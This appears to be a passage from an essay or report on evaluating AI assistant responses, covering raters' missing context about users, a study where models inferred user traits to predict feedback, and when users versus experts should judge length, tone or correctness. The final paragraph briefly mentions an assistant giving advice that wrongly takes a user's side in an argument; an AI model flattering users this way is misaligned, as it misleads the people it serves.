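A second difficulty is that raters don't know what the user knew, and people who study logs can seldom ask. A rater might approve a travel plan without knowing that the user is in a wheelchair. Context seems to help. When Hong and colleagues told five language models to work out what kind of person the user was before predicting the feedback, the models' accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 points. Asking a few users for a short note right after a complaint would help more, though those who agree may not be typical.

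The most serious objection to an expert standard is that it can overrule what users legitimately want. In UXBench, excessive length was the most common fault. An expert who checked the overly long responses for accuracy and completeness might have passed many of them, perhaps because they were so thorough. But a user who says that a birthday message for a sister is "way too long, she'd never read that" is relying on knowledge of the sister that an expert doesn't have.

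Users should have the final say on tone, length and taste, but the team should use tests and experts to check whether code runs or a claim is true. User ratings and these checks can conflict on a single response, as when a user is delighted by advice that wrongly takes their side in an argument. Averaging the two scores would hide the conflict, so the team should report them separately and say which one it used to make its decision.
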